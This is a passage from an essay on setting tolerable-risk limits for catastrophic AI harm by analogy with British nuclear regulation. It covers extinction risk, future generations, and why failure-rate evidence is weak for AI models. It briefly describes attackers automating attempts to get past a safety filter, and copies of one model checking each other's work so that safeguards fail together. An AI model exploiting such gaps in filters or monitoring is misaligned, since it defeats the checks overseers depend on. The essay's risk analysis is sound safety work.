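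One feature of British law, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, adapts to the size of the disaster. A 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. At an illustrative $5 million for each death prevented, eliminating that risk would justify spending $40 billion a year, so an AI developer under this duty could have to do much more even when the risk is this low. In practice, ONR, the nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors not to seek improvements below 1 in a million, which makes sense for a reactor with 10,000 neighbours but not for a technology that could kill everyone.

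### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. Counting them could change the societal limit enormously, but it wouldn't change the individual limit, because a person who never exists has no risk of death.

About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for 100,000 years, 13 trillion more people would be born, and counting each birth prevented by extinction as a death would tighten the slope-1 limit by a factor of about 1,600. With a discount rate of 5% a year, all future births would count as 2.6 billion lives, and the limit would fall by only a quarter. The size of the adjustment depends almost entirely on the discount rate and on how long humanity would otherwise last, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of either.

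Koessler and colleagues treat the value of future generations as an unresolved judgement. One view is that a harm needs a victim, and people who are never born are not victims. Few people think that contraception is like killing, which supports this view. But it also implies that if everyone alive chose to have no children and lived out a happy life, the end of humanity would harm nobody. Many people would still see a terrible loss in it. They can hold that extinction is worse than 8 billion deaths without counting every missing life as a death, but they would then need another way to decide how much worse it is.

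Nuclear rules don't settle how to value the existence of future people. ONR's draft requires operators to protect people "present and future" from radiation, but this refers to people who will exist and whom buried waste might harm.

How long a limit stays in force also matters to future people, because the risk accumulates. If every generation accepted a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 9.5% chance of going extinct within 100,000 years. A report that gives the probability of extinction separately from other catastrophes lets readers apply their own view of how much the future matters, which they can't do with a single total of expected deaths.

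### The evidence a limit needs

A limit is useful only if analysts can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. Operating records alone are rarely enough. To show with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in a million, an analyst would need about 3 million years of operation without an accident.

Reactor analysts build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The possible harm is also physically limited, because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can often specify and bound failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments.

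An AI model has no equivalent of the pump, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that developers fit to data all at once, and further training can change that behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI models with a power grid, where an analyst can diagram the generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. They liken analysing a model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

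Attackers make failure rates harder to use. Suppose a safety filter lets through one harmful request in 10,000. A valve with that failure rate would be fairly reliable, but an attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. Once the developer blocks the successful method, attackers will look for another, so last year's rate is a poor guide to next year's.

Shared failures are a serious problem for AI too, as they are for reactor pumps with a common defect. If a developer used copies of one model to do a task, check the work and watch for misconduct, several safeguards could easily fail together. Because copies share flaws, running 3 million of them for a year is not equivalent to 3 million years of experience.

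Even a long record might not help, because developers often replace their models within months. Touzet and colleagues add that outside researchers often lack access to the models' internal numbers. Analysts therefore rely on expert judgement, but for the worst outcomes the experts disagree about both the scenarios and their probabilities.

The contrast with reactors is real but easy to exaggerate. The 1975 reactor study also relied on guesses about shared failures, and its reviewers could not tell whether its estimate was too high or too low. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* records the objection that such figures were too uncertain to use, and defends publishing them anyway. But reactor engineers could improve their estimates over decades of work on similar machines, while AI analysts would have to improve theirs on systems that changed every few months.

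### What uncertain estimates can do

An estimate that is too uncertain to test against a limit can still show which safeguard works better. Suppose one safeguard would halve the number of attempted biological attacks, and another would cut their success rate by 80%. The second would prevent more deaths whether the original toll was one a year or a million. Both reductions apply to the same toll, so analysts only need to agree on the two percentages to compare the safeguards.

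Safeguards against different dangers are harder to rank. Suppose a safeguard against cyberattacks would prevent half of an expected 100 deaths a year, while one against biological attacks would prevent 90% of a toll that could be from 10 to 1,000 deaths a year. The second safeguard would save between 9 and 900 lives a year, compared with 50 for the first, so the ranking is uncertain. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the second safeguard would save more lives if the biological toll exceeds about 56 deaths a year. Researchers can focus on whether the toll is above that threshold instead of trying to find the exact number.

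Writing an estimate down also exposes its assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to record the evidence and reasoning behind each band, since a safety claim can fail if an unstated assumption is wrong.

Even a wide range of risk estimates can sometimes settle whether a system meets a limit. If the limit is a yearly risk of 1 in a million and every credible estimate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the system fails. If the estimates lie on both sides of the limit, the result depends on how the regulator combines them. Suppose an analyst thinks that yearly risks of 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely. The middle value just meets the limit, but the average is about 34 times the limit. If the regulator doesn't specify which to use, the developer can choose the middle value.

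A developer that must show a very low risk estimate to sell its product has a strong incentive to produce one. The survey of tolerable risks warns against rules that invite "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Independent audits would help, but an auditor who has no failure data can only check the reasoning behind the estimate.

Nuclear regulators consider engineering arguments as well as probabilities when they assess the worst accidents. In its draft, ONR calls for operators to show that large or early releases are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence, and to support the second claim with both kinds of evidence. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mixture in all five industries they studied, and they want AI developers to provide both kinds too. This is currently difficult because developers can't inspect a trained model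 and prove that it will never behave in a certain way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provably safe components. Until such systems exist, a developer can rule out some harms more convincingly by limiting what a model can reach, for example by not connecting it to laboratory equipment, than by calculating that it will probably not misuse the equipment.
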